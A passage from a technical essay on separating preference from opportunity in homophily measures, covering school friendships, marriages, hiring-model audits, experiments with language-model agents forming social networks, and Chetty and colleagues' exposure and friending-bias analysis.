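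The fit is worse for even smaller groups. In 48 of the 305 groups in the data, students had no friends of their own race. Those groups averaged 1.1% of their schools. At that share, a β of 7 would mean that about half of a group's friendships were with students of the same race.

The method probably contributes to the high estimates. Currarini and colleagues estimate all the βs together by requiring that q^β, summed over the races in a school, come to about 1, so one group's estimate affects the others'. In the school described earlier, White students were 51% and Black students 38%, and both had 85% of their friendships within their own race. Taken separately, a β of about 4 for White students and 6 for Black students would roughly match their shares of the school. But if β is 1 for White students, their term alone is 0.85. The terms for all other students can then add up to only about 0.15,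 so the β for Black students has to be nearly 12 or higher.

The estimate of 1 for White students is the lowest value the method allows. Currarini and colleagues attribute this partly to noise from very small groups, and they tried two alternatives. The first drops groups that make up less than 6% of their school. The second does the same and also estimates each race separately. The table shows these estimates beside the *x* that Franz and colleagues found for the same students.

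| Students | x | γ | β, all races together | β, without groups below 6% | β, one race at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 3.4 | 0.90 | 7 | 4.5 | 2.1 |
| Black | 5.7 | 0.55 | 7.5 | 6 | 3.4 |
| Hispanic | 0.8 | 0.65 | 2.5 | 3 | 1.3 |
| White | – | 0.75 | 1 | 1.1 | 2.1 |

Currarini and colleagues consider the last column less accurate because it leaves out how the groups in a school depend on each other, but it comes closer to the sorting seen in small groups. Even so, no single β reproduces the line for Asian students. Matching it takes a β of about 1.6 where they are 1% of the school, 2.0 at 5% and 2.6 at 10%, so if this is a meeting bias, it grows with their share of the school.

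Neither conclusion about the schools is secure. The meeting biases of 7 and 7.5 are much too strong for small minorities, but an intercept of zero doesn't show that opportunities were unbiased, because a meeting bias that increases with group size would also produce one.

The two papers also count different things as choice. Students in the 2010 model accept everyone they meet as a friend, and they decide only when to leave. If a student met people of all races equally but befriended only students of her own race, the model would record a meeting bias, because it assumes the mix of her friends matches the mix of people she met. Franz and colleagues would count the same behaviour as a high *x*. Their *x* and the first column of β both rank Black students first, Asian students second and Hispanic students third, so the papers differ mostly in what they call the sorting.

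This difference also weakens the argument in the 2009 draft by Currarini and colleagues that meetings must be biased. They argue that friendships across groups have to add up, so without biased meetings, if one group has more than its share of own-group friendships, another must have less. Since nearly all groups have more, they conclude that meetings are biased. But the argument fails once people can turn each other down. Suppose a school is split evenly between two groups, and everyone meets at random but accepts half as many of the other group as of their own. Both groups then have two-thirds of their friendships inside the group, even though meetings were unbiased.

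### Choosing where to look

Students can also choose whom they meet. Currarini and colleagues acknowledge that the meeting biases they report may include some choice, because students decide which clubs, sports and parties to join. Schools with more clubs and athletic activities had somewhat more sorting, with a correlation of 0.26. If people choose their surroundings, there may be no single answer to whether a disparity comes from choice or from opportunity.

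Currarini, Matheson and Vega-Redondo (2016), in *A simple model of homophily in social networks*, build a model around that decision. Each person has a fixed number of random chances to meet someone and decides where to use them. Searching only within one's own group takes no extra effort, while searching the whole population requires a fixed effort, such as learning a language or travelling across town. Nobody cares which group a friend or partner belongs to. They only want to meet enough different people, and those who search within a small group keep meeting the same ones.

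For example, suppose each person has ten chances to meet someone at random. On average, they will meet about 4.5 different people in a group of 5, 9.1 in a group of 50, and almost 10 in a large town. If searching the whole town is worth the effort only when it adds at least one acquaintance on average, members of a group of 42 or fewer will search the town, and members of a larger group will stay among themselves. Currarini, Matheson and Vega-Redondo prove that such a threshold exists and depends on the absolute number of people in the group. In a sufficiently large population, the group's share of the total doesn't matter.

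The small-minority test uses only a group's share of the population, and this can reverse its result. A group of 43 is 4.3% of a school of 1,000 and 21.5% of a school of 200. In either school, a minority that is small enough will be below the threshold, search widely and show almost no sorting. H goes to zero, so the test indicates that the sorting in larger groups comes from choice. In a state of a million people, a minority of 0.5% has 5,000 members, which is far above the threshold. They stay among themselves, so H is high even though *p* is tiny, and the test indicates an opportunity effect. The people and the costs are the same in both cases, but the result depends on whether *p* is small because the group has few members or because the rest of the population is large.

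Staying within the group is a choice, so one could defend the first verdict. But that choice doesn't come from a preference for one's own group, and a school could change it by making mixing easier. The second verdict matters for the original results, which showed an opportunity effect for marriages in states but none for friendships in schools. A minority that makes up less than 10% of the population has far more members in a state than in a school, so a threshold in absolute group size could produce that difference by itself.

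There is good evidence that absolute size matters. Schools with more than 1,000 students have more sorting than smaller schools at the same minority share, and Currarini and colleagues found a clear difference for small groups but not for large ones. The 2016 paper tests this on 55,676 students in 78 schools and about half a million marriages in 212 American cities. At a given population share, students from larger groups were more likely to have only own-race friends, and wives from larger groups were more likely to have a husband of their own race. The exceptions were White students and Black wives, for whom the effect was indistinguishable from zero. These are correlations, and large schools and cities differ from small ones in other ways. Still, an analyst running the small-minority test on people should at least compare settings of similar total size.

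Marriage adds a further complication because both partners have to be searching in the same place. If a large majority stays at home, members of small groups who search the whole city will mostly find members of other small groups. In a city of 100,000 with three minorities of 100 people each, the common pool has 300 people if only the minorities find it worthwhile to search widely. For any one of them, 99 of the other 299 are from the same group, so about a third of their marriages will be within the group, although it is only 0.1% of the city. If the majority grows tenfold, the group's share of the city falls to 0.01%, but the proportion of own-group marriages stays at a third. H therefore has a positive intercept even though nobody prefers their own group.

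In one sense the test is right about this city, because the people a minority member can meet do include far too many of their own group. But Franz and colleagues hoped the intercept would help find institutions that keep groups apart, and there is no such institution here. The majority's decision to stay at home created the minority's surroundings, so one group's choice produced the other group's opportunity effect.

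The decision not to search widely can also sustain itself. If nobody else searches widely, there is no point in paying to do it, so complete separation is always one stable outcome of the marriage model. Two cities with identical populations and costs might settle into different patterns, and no comparison based on *p* could explain the difference.

The marriage records partly support this account. Wives from groups with at most 50 members in a city married into small groups (fewer than 500 members) about 5 percentage points more often than population shares predict. The excess was close to zero for groups of 50 to 200 and slightly negative for larger ones. Friendships, which need only one student to name another, showed no clear excess at any group size. The model predicts this pattern, but 5 points is a small effect. If small groups met only each other, as in the imaginary city, the excess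 would be many times larger.

Search costs probably don't fully replace preference as an explanation. Currarini and colleagues looked at students who had at least one friend of another race, as a rough stand-in for those who search widely. Among White and Hispanic students in this group, the share of friends from other races was about what random choice would give. Among Black and Asian students, it was 19 to 20 percentage points below what random choice would give. Selecting students who already had such a friend pushes these shares up, so the results for White and Hispanic students are weak evidence that they had no preference. The large shortfall for Black and Asian students remains despite this selection, which points to some preference or to a further bias in whom they met.

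### One preference, different odds

The remaining premise is that a constant preference multiplies the odds of an own-group tie by the same factor at every minority share. In *Preference or opportunity?*, Flache and Stark (2009) used simulations to check a similar assumption in other school friendship research that had treated such odds as a measure of preference.

Flache and Stark simulated schools of 50 students, with minorities from 10% to 50%. At each of 5,000 steps, a randomly chosen student could add a friend, drop one or do nothing, and was more likely to make changes that brought a larger immediate benefit. The first friends were worth a lot, but each additional one was worth less, until another friend became a burden. A friend who returned the friendship was worth somewhat more. In one set of runs students were indifferent to group, and in another they gave a friend from their own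 group a fixed extra value, which was the same in every school. Each condition was run 100 times.

They then calculated an odds ratio, which is the odds that two students from the same group are friends divided by the odds for two students from different groups. Among indifferent students, it stayed near 1 at every minority size. With the fixed preference, it rose from about 2.9 for a 10% minority to 12.8 when the groups were equal in size. An analyst who used the odds ratio to measure preference would conclude that students in the mixed schools cared far more about group membership.

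A more elaborate method did not solve the problem. Researchers had used exponential random graph models to separate preference from opportunity. These models estimate how much a shared characteristic raises the log-odds of a tie, allowing for other features of the network. In the simulated schools, they gave a same-group coefficient of 0.78 when the minority was 10% of the school and 1.90 when the groups were equal in size. The same preference therefore appeared to multiply the odds of friendship by 2.2 in one school and 6.7 in the other.

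Flache and Stark attribute the difference to two features of friendship. People would rather have a friend from another group than no friend, and once they have enough friends, they have little reason to look for more. A minority student in the 10% school wants about a dozen friends but has only four potential friends from the same group, so most have to come from the majority. In the evenly split school, there are 24 potential friends from the same group, so a student can find all dozen there. The student in the 10% school looks more open to the other group only because fewer friends from the same group are available.

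The simulation leaves out people's tendency to befriend friends of friends, which is strong in real networks, and Flache and Stark offer no corrected estimate. They show that a constant preference can produce the pattern, but they don't show that preferences in real schools are constant. Moody (2001) suggested that preference changes with diversity, because race is most salient when diversity is moderate and a minority might threaten the majority's position. Such a change would affect the small-minority test less than studies of evenly mixed schools, because the test uses only minorities below 10%.

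Preference can also vary within a group. *What drives ethnic homophily* followed German adolescents over time, using the kind of statistical model that Flache and Stark recommend. Students who identified strongly with their ethnic group befriended others who did too, and excluded members of the same group who identified weakly. A single *x* for a whole minority averages over these differences. It also counts weak identifiers as own-group options for strong identifiers, who would not choose them.

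Limited capacity affects the size of the small-minority test's estimates more than the sign of the intercept. With *K* possible contacts, *k* friends and unbiased opportunities, a minority student's share of own-group friends averages at most *pK/k*. This bound goes to zero as *p* does, so running out of own-group contacts doesn't create a false intercept.

It does limit *x*. Franz and colleagues assume that *K* is much larger than *k*, but the relevant comparison is between own-group contacts and own-group friends. With their suggested figures of 30 contacts and 6 friends, a student in a 5% minority has on average 1.5 own-group contacts, so on average at most a quarter of the student's friends can be from the same group. But the line they fitted for Black students implies about a third at that share, or two friends out of six. These students must be finding friends in a wider circle than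 one random class, or in classes that are not random. The figure of 30 was only a rough guide, so this doesn't prove an opportunity effect, but it makes the near-zero intercept harder to take at face value.

The ceiling also complicates the comparison between friendship and marriage. For very small minorities, the largest *x* the test can give is about K/k − 1, which is 4 with these figures. For marriage, where *k* is 1, the same 30 contacts would allow an *x* of up to 29. Some of the gap between an *x* of 14.7 for Black Americans' marriages and 5.7 for Black students' friendships may therefore arise because people look for one spouse and several friends.

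## What the test can and cannot detect in a model that selects people

A screening model belongs to no group, and applicants don't choose it in return. This removes two problems with the school and marriage data, where the majority could turn the minority down and people could decide how widely to search.

Sorting fades among people in a rare group because they seldom meet each other. But a screening model scores every application it receives, so being rare does not protect a group from a biased score.

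### The preference, the pool and the training data

A learned preference is a response to the group signal alone, such as a stated gender, a first name or a women's sports team listed under hobbies. Suppose an auditor changes the first name on one application from a man's to a woman's, changes nothing else in the pool, and the application drops off the shortlist. If the model always gives the same output for the same input, the name caused the change.

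The recorded pool (the applications on file) and the effective pool (the ones the model compared) both describe the moment of decision. The training data describe a separate group of people, whose make-up may have produced the model's preference. A model trained on the past hires of a firm that hired almost only men might learn to mark down any sign that an applicant is a woman. Those past hires partly reflect who applied years ago, but the penalty is a choice effect at the moment of decision, because the model would apply the same penalty to a pool that was half women.

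In a plot across vacancies, today's pool varies but the training data don't, so the plot can't show where a preference came from. The plot also works only if every vacancy uses the same model. If each employer trains its own model on its own past applicants, employers with few women in today's pool probably had few in the training data as well. The strength of the preference could then vary with *p*, and an analyst would mistake a difference between models for an effect of the pool.

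### A penalty that seems to fade

Franz and colleagues did not consider a chooser from outside both groups. The algebra for that case, here and in the next two parts, extends their model and is not a published result.

Let a minority applicant be *w* times as likely to be picked as an otherwise equal majority applicant. If the model picks one person from a pool with minority share *p*, the minority's expected share of the picks is

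q = wp / (wp + 1 − p)

This is also a good approximation for a shortlist that takes a few people from a large pool. In odds, q / (1 − q) = w × p / (1 − p), so the selection-rate ratio is exactly *w* at every minority share. The Coleman index is

H = (w − 1)p / [1 + (w − 1)p]

and goes to zero with *p* whatever the value of *w*. The table shows a model that halves a minority applicant's chances (w = 0.5). For comparison, the last column gives H for a model that never picks a minority applicant at all.

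| p | q | Gap (q − p) | Selection-rate ratio | H | H under total exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33.3% | −16.7 points | 0.5 | −0.333 | −1.000 |
| 25% | 14.3% | −10.7 points | 0.5 | −0.143 | −0.333 |
| 10% | 5.3% | −4.7 points | 0.5 | −0.053 | −0.111 |
| 2% | 1.0% | −1.0 points | 0.5 | −0.010 | −0.020 |

The gap and the Coleman index are close to zero in the bottom row, but the ratio, which compares individual applicants' chances, hasn't changed.

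The choice of measure can reverse the test's result. The alternative index that Currarini, Jackson and Pin mention for under-selection divides the shortfall by *p*. For the same model, this index is 0.33 when the minority is half the pool and 0.49 when the minority is 2% of it, and it approaches 0.5 as the minority's share approaches zero. An analyst who applied the small-minority rule to this index would find that the disparity persists and attribute it to the pool. Using Coleman's index on the same shortlists, the analyst would attribute the disparity to choice.

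The intercept can't show whether a model never selects members of a tiny group. Even in the worst case, total exclusion, q = 0 and the Coleman index is −p / (1 − p), which also goes to zero as p shrinks. A model that rejects every member of a 1% minority has an H of −0.0101, exactly the same as a model that halves the chances of a 2% minority. The slope at p = 0 still reflects the exclusion because it equals w − 1, but for a penalty it can only lie between 0 and −1, whereas the slopes in the marriage data were mostly above 3.

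A constant *w* is also a simplification. Many screening models score each applicant, and the employer takes those with the highest scores. Suppose scores in both groups follow the same bell curve, and the model subtracts a quarter of a standard deviation from every minority score. With this fixed penalty, the selection-rate ratio is 0.80 if the cut-off admits half of the majority applicants, 0.63 if it admits a tenth of them, and 0.50 if it admits one in a hundred. When the vacancies with the fewest minority applicants are also the most competitive, the ratio will fall as *p* falls even though neither the model nor the route into the pool has changed. A plot should therefore compare vacancies with similar selection rates.

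### A filter that looks like a preference

Now let a filter run before the model, and let *f* be the minority's pass rate divided by the majority's. The filter multiplies the minority's odds in the pool by *f*, and the model multiplies them again by *w*:

q / (1 − q) = w × f × p / (1 − p)

The selection-rate ratio, measured against the recorded pool, is *wf*. In the earlier location-filter example, *f* is one third, so a neutral model behind that filter gives the same ratio as a model with *w* = 1/3 and no filter. The two systems have the same *q* at every value of *p*, so they also have the same gap, Coleman index and any other measure calculated from *p* and *q*. An analyst therefore cannot distinguish them by plotting these measures against *p*, however many vacancies the plot covers.

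The two factors can also cancel. If a filter halves the minority's odds and the model then doubles them, the ratio is 1 and the records show no disparity. An employer who removed only the model's preference would lower the ratio to 1/2, because the filter would still be in place.

Differences in the rest of the record add a third factor. If minority applicants have stronger qualifications on average, the model may pick them more often without using the group signal. If that advantage is the same at every minority share, it multiplies the ratio just as *w* and *f* do. So the ratio estimates the learned preference only if the two groups' records are comparable and no filter treated the groups differently.

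If a filter removes a fixed fraction of minority applicants, the clustering share π also approaches zero as the minority shrinks. An auditor who followed the original rule would therefore clear the pool even if the filter had caused the whole disparity.

### A guaranteed place on the slate

An opportunity effect leaves an intercept only if it keeps presenting minority candidates to the model as they become rare in the recorded pool. Some employers might do this deliberately, for example by requiring every slate of eight candidates to include one from the minority. If a vacancy attracts 100 applicants, one of them from the minority, and a neutral model picks one person from the slate, the minority applicant has a 12.5% chance of being picked. The other 99 share the remaining 87.5%, or about 0.88% each. The selection-rate ratio is 14.1, although the model gives everyone on the slate the same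 chance.

If the model instead halved the minority candidate's weight, that candidate's chance would be 0.5 / 7.5, or 6.7%, and the ratio would still be about 7. An auditor who had only the applications on file would conclude that the system strongly favoured the minority, even though the model was biased against it.

The general formula comes from the original expression for a minority member's surroundings, p̄ = π + (1 − π)p, which now describes the effective pool. Dividing the odds of *q* by the odds of *p* gives

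selection-rate ratio = w[1 + π / ((1 − π)p)]

This suggests that, for an outside chooser, it is better to plot the ratio against 1/p. A fixed preference or a fixed filter gives a flat line, while a guaranteed presence gives a rising line with slope wπ / (1 − π). The line has a height of *w* when extended back to 1/p = 0, so dividing the slope by that height gives π / (1 − π) and hence π. A filter that acts after the guarantee multiplies both the height and the slope, so the plot still gives only the product of *w* and *f*. But the relation is a straight line at every minority share, so this plot avoids the false intercepts that curvature produces when H is plotted against *p*.

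The next table uses this formula, with one place in eight reserved for the minority (π = 0.125).

| p | 1/p | Ratio: w = 0.5, no reserved place | Ratio: w = 1, reserved place | Ratio: w = 0.5, reserved place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 0.50 | 1.29 | 0.64 |
| 10% | 10 | 0.50 | 2.43 | 1.21 |
| 5% | 20 | 0.50 | 3.86 | 1.93 |
| 2% | 50 | 0.50 | 8.14 | 4.07 |
| 1% | 100 | 0.50 | 15.29 | 7.64 |

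At 1%, the neutral model's ratio is 15.3 rather than 14.1 because the formula assumes the other seven places are filled at random, so minority candidates occasionally get some of them. In the last column, the ratio passes 1 at a minority share of about 14%. In the records, the same model using the same rule appears biased against the minority above that share and in its favour below it.

The line can't rise forever, because a rule can't place a candidate who didn't apply. If each vacancy has 100 applicants and the minority share is 0.1%, about 90% of vacancies have no minority applicant. The ratio then levels off near 12.5, a one-in-eight chance divided by a one-in-a-hundred chance, and H does go to zero. Any intercept in the Coleman plot is therefore extrapolated from minority shares at which the guarantee still works.

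The ratio can rise without anyone reserving a place if the effective pool loses minority candidates more slowly than the recorded pool does. Under the meeting bias that Currarini and colleagues proposed for schools, with β = 2, a minority of 1% would make up 10% of the people its members meet, and the ratio for a neutral chooser would be 11. For a minority of 0.01%, it would be 101. H goes to zero as the minority shrinks under this bias, so the ratio plot can detect a kind of opportunity effect that the original test misses. However, the ratio would also rise if the model gave minority candidates more weight when they were rare.

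### Choosers that belong to a group

Some systems choose on behalf of someone who does have a group. A contact recommender, for example, suggests people for a user to follow or befriend. For a minority user, *w* is the extra weight the software gives to accounts from the user's own group, and p̄ is that group's share of the accounts it considers. The original formulas then apply without changes. A recommender might search among friends of friends, as many people do when they look for contacts. If minority users are mostly friends with each other, this search would keep finding minority accounts even on a platform where they are very rare, and H would have an intercept above zero. The resulting ties would also depend on which suggestions users accept, so they would reflect both the software's weighting and the users' own preferences.

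Language-model agents that form ties are even closer to the original setting. In a typical experiment, the researcher tells a language model that it is a person with a certain age, gender or political party, shows it a list of other people and asks whom it would befriend. The researcher knows who was on the list. If the list was the whole population or a random sample, opportunities are unbiased by design, and the researcher can calculate *w* directly.

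In *Homophily-Induced Emergence of Biased Structures in LLM-Based Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025) started with four connected members, evenly split on one attribute such as gender or political orientation, and added members one at a time until the network had 350. For each newcomer, they gave a model a random sample of 50 members, listing each member's attribute and number of connections, and had it pick three. Across four models, the assortativity for political orientation was between 0.94 and 0.98, on a scale where 0 means random mixing and 1 means that every tie stays within a group. For two groups of equal size, that means 97% to 99% of ties were between members with the same politics.

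Even a preference this strong would have less effect on ties as one side became rare. With a minority share of 1%, a list of 50 would contain half a minority member on average, so no more than about 17% of a minority newcomer's three ties could go to the minority. If own-group options never ran out, a group weight of 50 would imply a share of about a third, so the list would be the tighter limit. The random list limits the model just as a random class limits a student. An experiment that lowered the minority share in this set-up would find an intercept of zero whatever the model preferred.

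### How strongly language models sort by party

Political affiliation produces the strongest sorting in most of these experiments. In *LLMs Generate Structurally Realistic Social Networks But Overestimate Political Homophily*, Chang, Chaszczewicz and colleagues (2024) gave models 50 invented Americans, described by gender, age, race, religion and party. Their main results come from GPT-3.5 Turbo, which generated 30 networks with each prompting method. When the model chose friends for one person at a time and was given only the others' profiles, cross-party ties were 82% rarer than expected by chance. When it was also given the friendships formed so far, they were 66% rarer. In the paper's comparison data from Twitter, they were 47% rarer. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B produced no cross-party ties.

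Party correlates with race and religion, so an apparent preference about party might have been a preference about one of those. Chang and colleagues therefore shuffled the attributes among the 50 people, which broke the correlations. Party remained by far the strongest factor, which is good evidence of a preference about party itself. Researchers can't run this check on real marriages. Adding hobbies and interests didn't weaken the effect, because the model had also written the interests and had given "social justice" to 62.5% of Democrats and 0.2% of Republicans.

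Kilaru, Manikyala and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLMs Generate Realistic Social Networks?*, extended this design to 192 networks, again with 50 people (26 Republicans and 24 Democrats). They varied the prompt's language, the country it named, the prompting method and the size of the GPT-4.1 model. They divided the share of ties within a group by the share expected by chance. For party, this ratio stayed between 1.57 and 1.79 across four languages and four prompting methods, and they call political sorting remarkably stable across languages.

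That range covers a larger difference in preference than the numbers suggest. With two groups of nearly equal size, the measure can't exceed about 2.04, so strong preferences produce similar values near that limit. Converted into odds, 1.57 corresponds to a group weight of about 3.5 and 1.79 to about 7.5. The table applies the same conversion to the other studies. The weights are approximate because they pool the choices of both parties.

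| Networks | Approximate own-party weight (w) |
|---|---|
| Twitter users, in the comparison by Chang and colleagues | 2.7 |
| Chang and colleagues, model sees profiles and existing friendships | 5 |
| Chang and colleagues, model sees profiles only | 10 |
| Kilaru and colleagues, all languages and methods | 3.5 to 7.5 |
| Mehdizadeh and Hilbert, four models | 32 to 92 |

The prompt probably explains much of the spread. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert gave the models one attribute and a count of connections, so the models had little else to choose by. Chang and colleagues also found that the model sorted more strongly on each attribute when it was the only one shown. A group weight from such an experiment describes a model together with a prompt, and an auditor can't assume it applies to a hiring tool that reads whole applications. The tested models are also several generations old.

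When Kilaru and colleagues asked for the whole network in a single prompt, age scored higher than party, 1.82 against 1.61, and they concluded that age had replaced party as the main factor. They also warn that such scores aren't comparable across attributes with different baselines, and the ranking may not hold once the scores are converted to odds. The weight for party is then about 3.9. The weight for age would be higher only if two random people on the list were in the same age group more than about 39% of the time, which is plausible only with a few broad age groups.

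### Favouring one group, whoever is choosing

The original model has a single own-group weight, but language models sometimes also favour one group regardless of who is choosing, as a hiring model might. In the gender networks of Mehdizadeh and Hilbert, about 45% of ties ran from a new woman to an existing woman, and about 25% from a new man to an existing man. If half the newcomers were women, women chose women about 90% of the time and men chose women about 50%.

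An own-group weight of 3 combined with a weight of 3 in favour of women would reproduce both figures if the lists were half women. The two weights multiply to 9 when a woman is choosing and cancel when a man is. An analyst who treated women as the minority would estimate *x* at 8 and report a strong own-group preference, but treating men as the minority would give an estimate of zero for the same models with the same preferences. In another analysis, which covered six of the gender networks, women had 7.4 connections on average and men had 4.5.

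Something similar happens with parties. In *Validating LLM-generated political networks with survey-reported partisan exposure*, Tonin, Tizzoni and colleagues (2026) based 100 personas on respondents to an American election survey, who had reported how many of their friends and relatives were Democrats or Republicans. They used five models to generate 1,000 networks. Llama 3.1 70B separated the parties too sharply, by more than one point on the survey's five-point scale. Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B mostly gave everyone, including Republicans, too few Republican friends. The 100 personas may not match the circles that respondents had in mind, which could explain part of the shortfall but not the difference between models, since all five chose from the same people.

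Tonin and colleagues also found that two networks with almost the same political assortativity could give the same person quite different mixes of friends, sometimes differing by one point on the five-point scale. Like assortativity, the Coleman index is an average, so two systems with the same H may still treat individuals differently.

### When nobody sets the list

Choice and opportunity are harder to separate when agents find each other themselves. In *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, Hashemi and Macy (2026) studied 32,000 agents on Chirper.ai, a social network whose users are all language-model agents. They found that agents were 1.91 times as likely to follow others who posted similar content, with similarity measured when the agents connected. But the agents could search posts by keyword and browse trending topics. An agent that searches for posts about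 cats will mostly find agents that write about cats, and it may follow them without preferring them to anyone else it has seen.

Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri (2026), in *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents*, studied how masculine or feminine the agents' language was on the same platform. In the first eight weeks, a one-standard-deviation difference between two agents reduced the odds of a new tie by 17.5%. The tendency reversed slightly between weeks 17 and 32 and later returned. Fadaei and colleagues attribute the early pattern to selection rather than to agents growing more alike after they connect. But their model uses the recorded pool, counting every pair of unconnected agents as a possible tie. The selection they report may therefore include the effect of which accounts an agent came across.

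Earlier ties can also shape later opportunities. *Network Formation and Dynamics Among Multi-LLMs* (2024) estimated what drives models' choices in real friendship networks and found that similarity mattered most. In most cases, the models also favoured people with whom they already shared connections. An agent that starts with a few friends from its own group would then keep adding those friends' friends, and the sorting could grow without any change in *w*.

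None of the experiments with fixed lists or random samples varied the groups' shares. Chang and colleagues, Kilaru and colleagues, and Tonin and colleagues each used one set of people throughout, and Mehdizadeh and Hilbert began with an even split. When Chang and colleagues compared pairs of groups, they left out any group with fewer than 10 of the 50 people (20%). Kilaru and colleagues say their design can't show how political sorting would change with less balanced parties.

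*Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (2026) adds a language model to Schelling's simulation of residential segregation, in which agents move if too few of their neighbours are like them. Each group's share of the agents can be adjusted, but the language model only judges whether a neighbour counts as similar, and a fixed rule decides who moves. Changing the minority share would therefore test the rule more than the model's preference.

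With random lists, the intercept is zero by design, so the reason to vary the shares is to check whether *w* stays the same. Some of the data for this may already exist. In one of their methods, Kilaru and colleagues showed the model 12 randomly chosen people at a time, using a fixed random seed, so others should be able to reconstruct the lists. By chance, most of those lists would have contained between three and nine people from the chooser's own party. That variation would be enough to check whether the own-party weight depends on the mix, but only for shares between about 25% and 75%, far above the range that the small-minority test was designed for.

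## Measuring the available pool directly

Analysts use the small-minority test when they can't observe opportunities directly and have to infer them from a trend across settings. An analyst who has a record of who was available, or who controls the audience, can compare choices made from the same opportunities and doesn't need to extrapolate. This approach also works when neither group is small. Researchers have used it to study friendships between richer and poorer people, and to find out who sees job adverts.

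### Exposure and friending bias

Chetty, Jackson and colleagues (2022) used such a record in *Social capital II*, covering 70.3 million American Facebook users aged 25 to 44. They predicted each user's socioeconomic status from details such as neighbourhood income, college and phone model, and split the users at the median into a richer and a poorer half. They were able to match about 30% of friendships to a school, college, workplace, neighbourhood, religious group or recreational group that both friends belonged to.

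*Exposure* is the richer members' share of a group divided by 50%, their share of the population. *Friending bias* measures how far friendships fall short of that exposure. It is 1 − f/s, where *f* is the richer share of the friends a person makes in the group and *s* is the richer share of the group's members. A person's *connectedness*, the richer share of all their friends divided by 50%, is then a sum over groups:

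connectedness = sum of [share of friends made in the group × exposure × (1 − friending bias)]

Suppose a poorer woman makes 60% of her friends at a school where 40% of students are richer, and 30% of the friends she makes there are richer. Her exposure is 0.8 and her friending bias is 1 − 0.30/0.40, or 0.25, so the school contributes 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.36 to her connectedness. She makes the rest of her friends at a church where 30% of members and 33% of her friends are richer. Her exposure there is 0.6 and her friending bias is −0.1, so the church contributes 0.4 × 0.6 × 1.1 = 0.264. Her total connectedness is 0.624, so about 31% of her friends are richer.

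It follows from the definitions that a poorer person's friending bias is the Coleman index of their friendships within that one group. Exposure is 1 − π, where π is the clustering share of their surroundings. For someone who makes all their friends in one group,

1 − H = exposure × (1 − friending bias)

The model behind the small-minority test contains the same product. Franz, Marsili and Pin had to infer π from a fitted line, but Chetty and colleagues could count it, even for the poorer half of a population, a group far too large for the small-minority test.

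The average poorer person in these data has a connectedness of 0.83 and the average richer person 1.53. Chetty and colleagues calculated how much of this gap would close in steps. Giving poorer people the same mix of settings as richer people, such as more friends from college, would close 12% of it. Then giving them the same exposure within each setting would close another 42%, and friending bias accounts for the remaining 46%. Chetty and colleagues count the mix of settings as part of exposure, so they report that exposure and friending bias each explain about half of the social disconnection between richer and poorer people.

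The split depends on the order of the steps, because the factors multiply and each has its largest effect when changed last. Equalising friending bias before exposure attributes 34% of the gap to friending bias and 54% to exposure. The split also depends on the comparison. Between the postal areas where poorer people are most and least connected, exposure explains 73% of the difference and friending bias 16%.

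### When the pool changes by chance

Richer and poorer people might have different friends even if they had the same opportunities, so a split of this kind can't show what would happen if the pool changed. Chetty and colleagues therefore compared cohorts within the same high school, because the share of students from the richest fifth of families varies largely by chance from one cohort to the next. When that share was 10 percentage points higher, the share of the poorest students' friends who came from those families was 8.9 points higher. This implies a friending bias of 0.11 towards the additional students, the same as the average bias in the data. The effect was smaller in schools where other cohorts had shown more friending bias.

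A second comparison used birthdays. In Texas, a child who turns five on 1 September starts school a year earlier than one who turns five on 2 September. Two otherwise similar children can therefore be in cohorts with different shares of richer students. Children in the cohort with the larger share made more friends among richer students, and again the effect was larger in schools with little friending bias. Together, these results are good evidence that changing the available pool affects who students befriend.

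Chance differences between cohorts are usually small, so comparing cohorts doesn't show that friending bias would stay the same after a large change in the mix of richer and poorer students. Across schools, friending bias is highest where the two groups are about equally common. If the group weight were constant, the Coleman index of poorer students would keep rising as their share grew. So either the weight varies with the mix, or evenly mixed schools do more to keep their students apart.

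### What exposure misses inside a school

Schools can keep students apart by sorting them into classes. Suppose a school has 100 richer and 100 poorer students in two tracks. The upper track has 70 richer and 30 poorer students, the lower track has 30 richer and 70 poorer, and everyone makes friends at random within their own track. On average, 42% of a poorer student's friends will be richer, although richer students are 50% of the school. The school's friending bias is 0.16, even though no student prefers richer or poorer friends.

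Walter Payton and Evanston Township, two large high schools in the Chicago area, show how much this could matter. They have similar shares of students from richer families, but friending bias is much higher at Evanston. Payton admits students by an entrance exam, while Evanston takes everyone in its area. Evanston's students have a wider range of academic preparation, and the school separates them more by class. Across the country, friending bias is higher in schools that enrol more students in advanced and gifted classes. At Lake Highlands High in Texas, students had split up among three lunchrooms, partly according to where they could get cheap or free lunches, and the school has since built a single cafeteria.

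Chetty and colleagues acknowledge that the line between exposure and friending bias depends on the level at which they measure exposure. They chose whole schools because policies such as busing and new attendance boundaries move students between schools. For a head teacher deciding how to form classes, the class would be the better unit, and some of the friending bias would then count as exposure. An auditor of a hiring system faces the same decision. A filter inside the software counts as part of the choice if the auditor measures the pool before the filter runs, and as part of the opportunities if the auditor measures it afterward.

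### When one group makes more ties

A friending bias of zero isn't quite neutral either. Richer people in the Facebook data have 25.4% more friends than poorer people, so in an evenly mixed group they would make up more than half of everyone's friends even if nobody cared about status. Chetty and colleagues calculate that friending bias would then be −0.11. The average in neighbourhoods is 0.17. If an evenly mixed neighbourhood had that average bias, poorer residents would appear to give their own group a weight of 1.4, but the weight would be about 1.8 after adjusting for richer residents' extra friendships.

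Sajjadi and colleagues, whose criticism of the Coleman index appeared earlier, build this allowance into their measure. They start from a *null model*, a version of the network where group membership has no influence. They cut every tie in half, leaving each person with as many loose ends as they had ties, and consider all the ways of joining the ends at random. They use combinatorics to calculate the probability of each possible number of ties between the groups. To add a preference, they weight every tie within a group by *h* and every tie between groups by 1 − *h*, and find the *h* that makes the observed number of ties between groups most likely. A value of 0.5 means no preference, and *h* / (1 − *h*) corresponds to the group weight.

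For large networks there is a shortcut. Let e_AB be the number of ties between groups A and B, and let e_AA and e_BB be twice the number of ties within each. Then

h / (1 − h) = √(e_AA × e_BB) / e_AB

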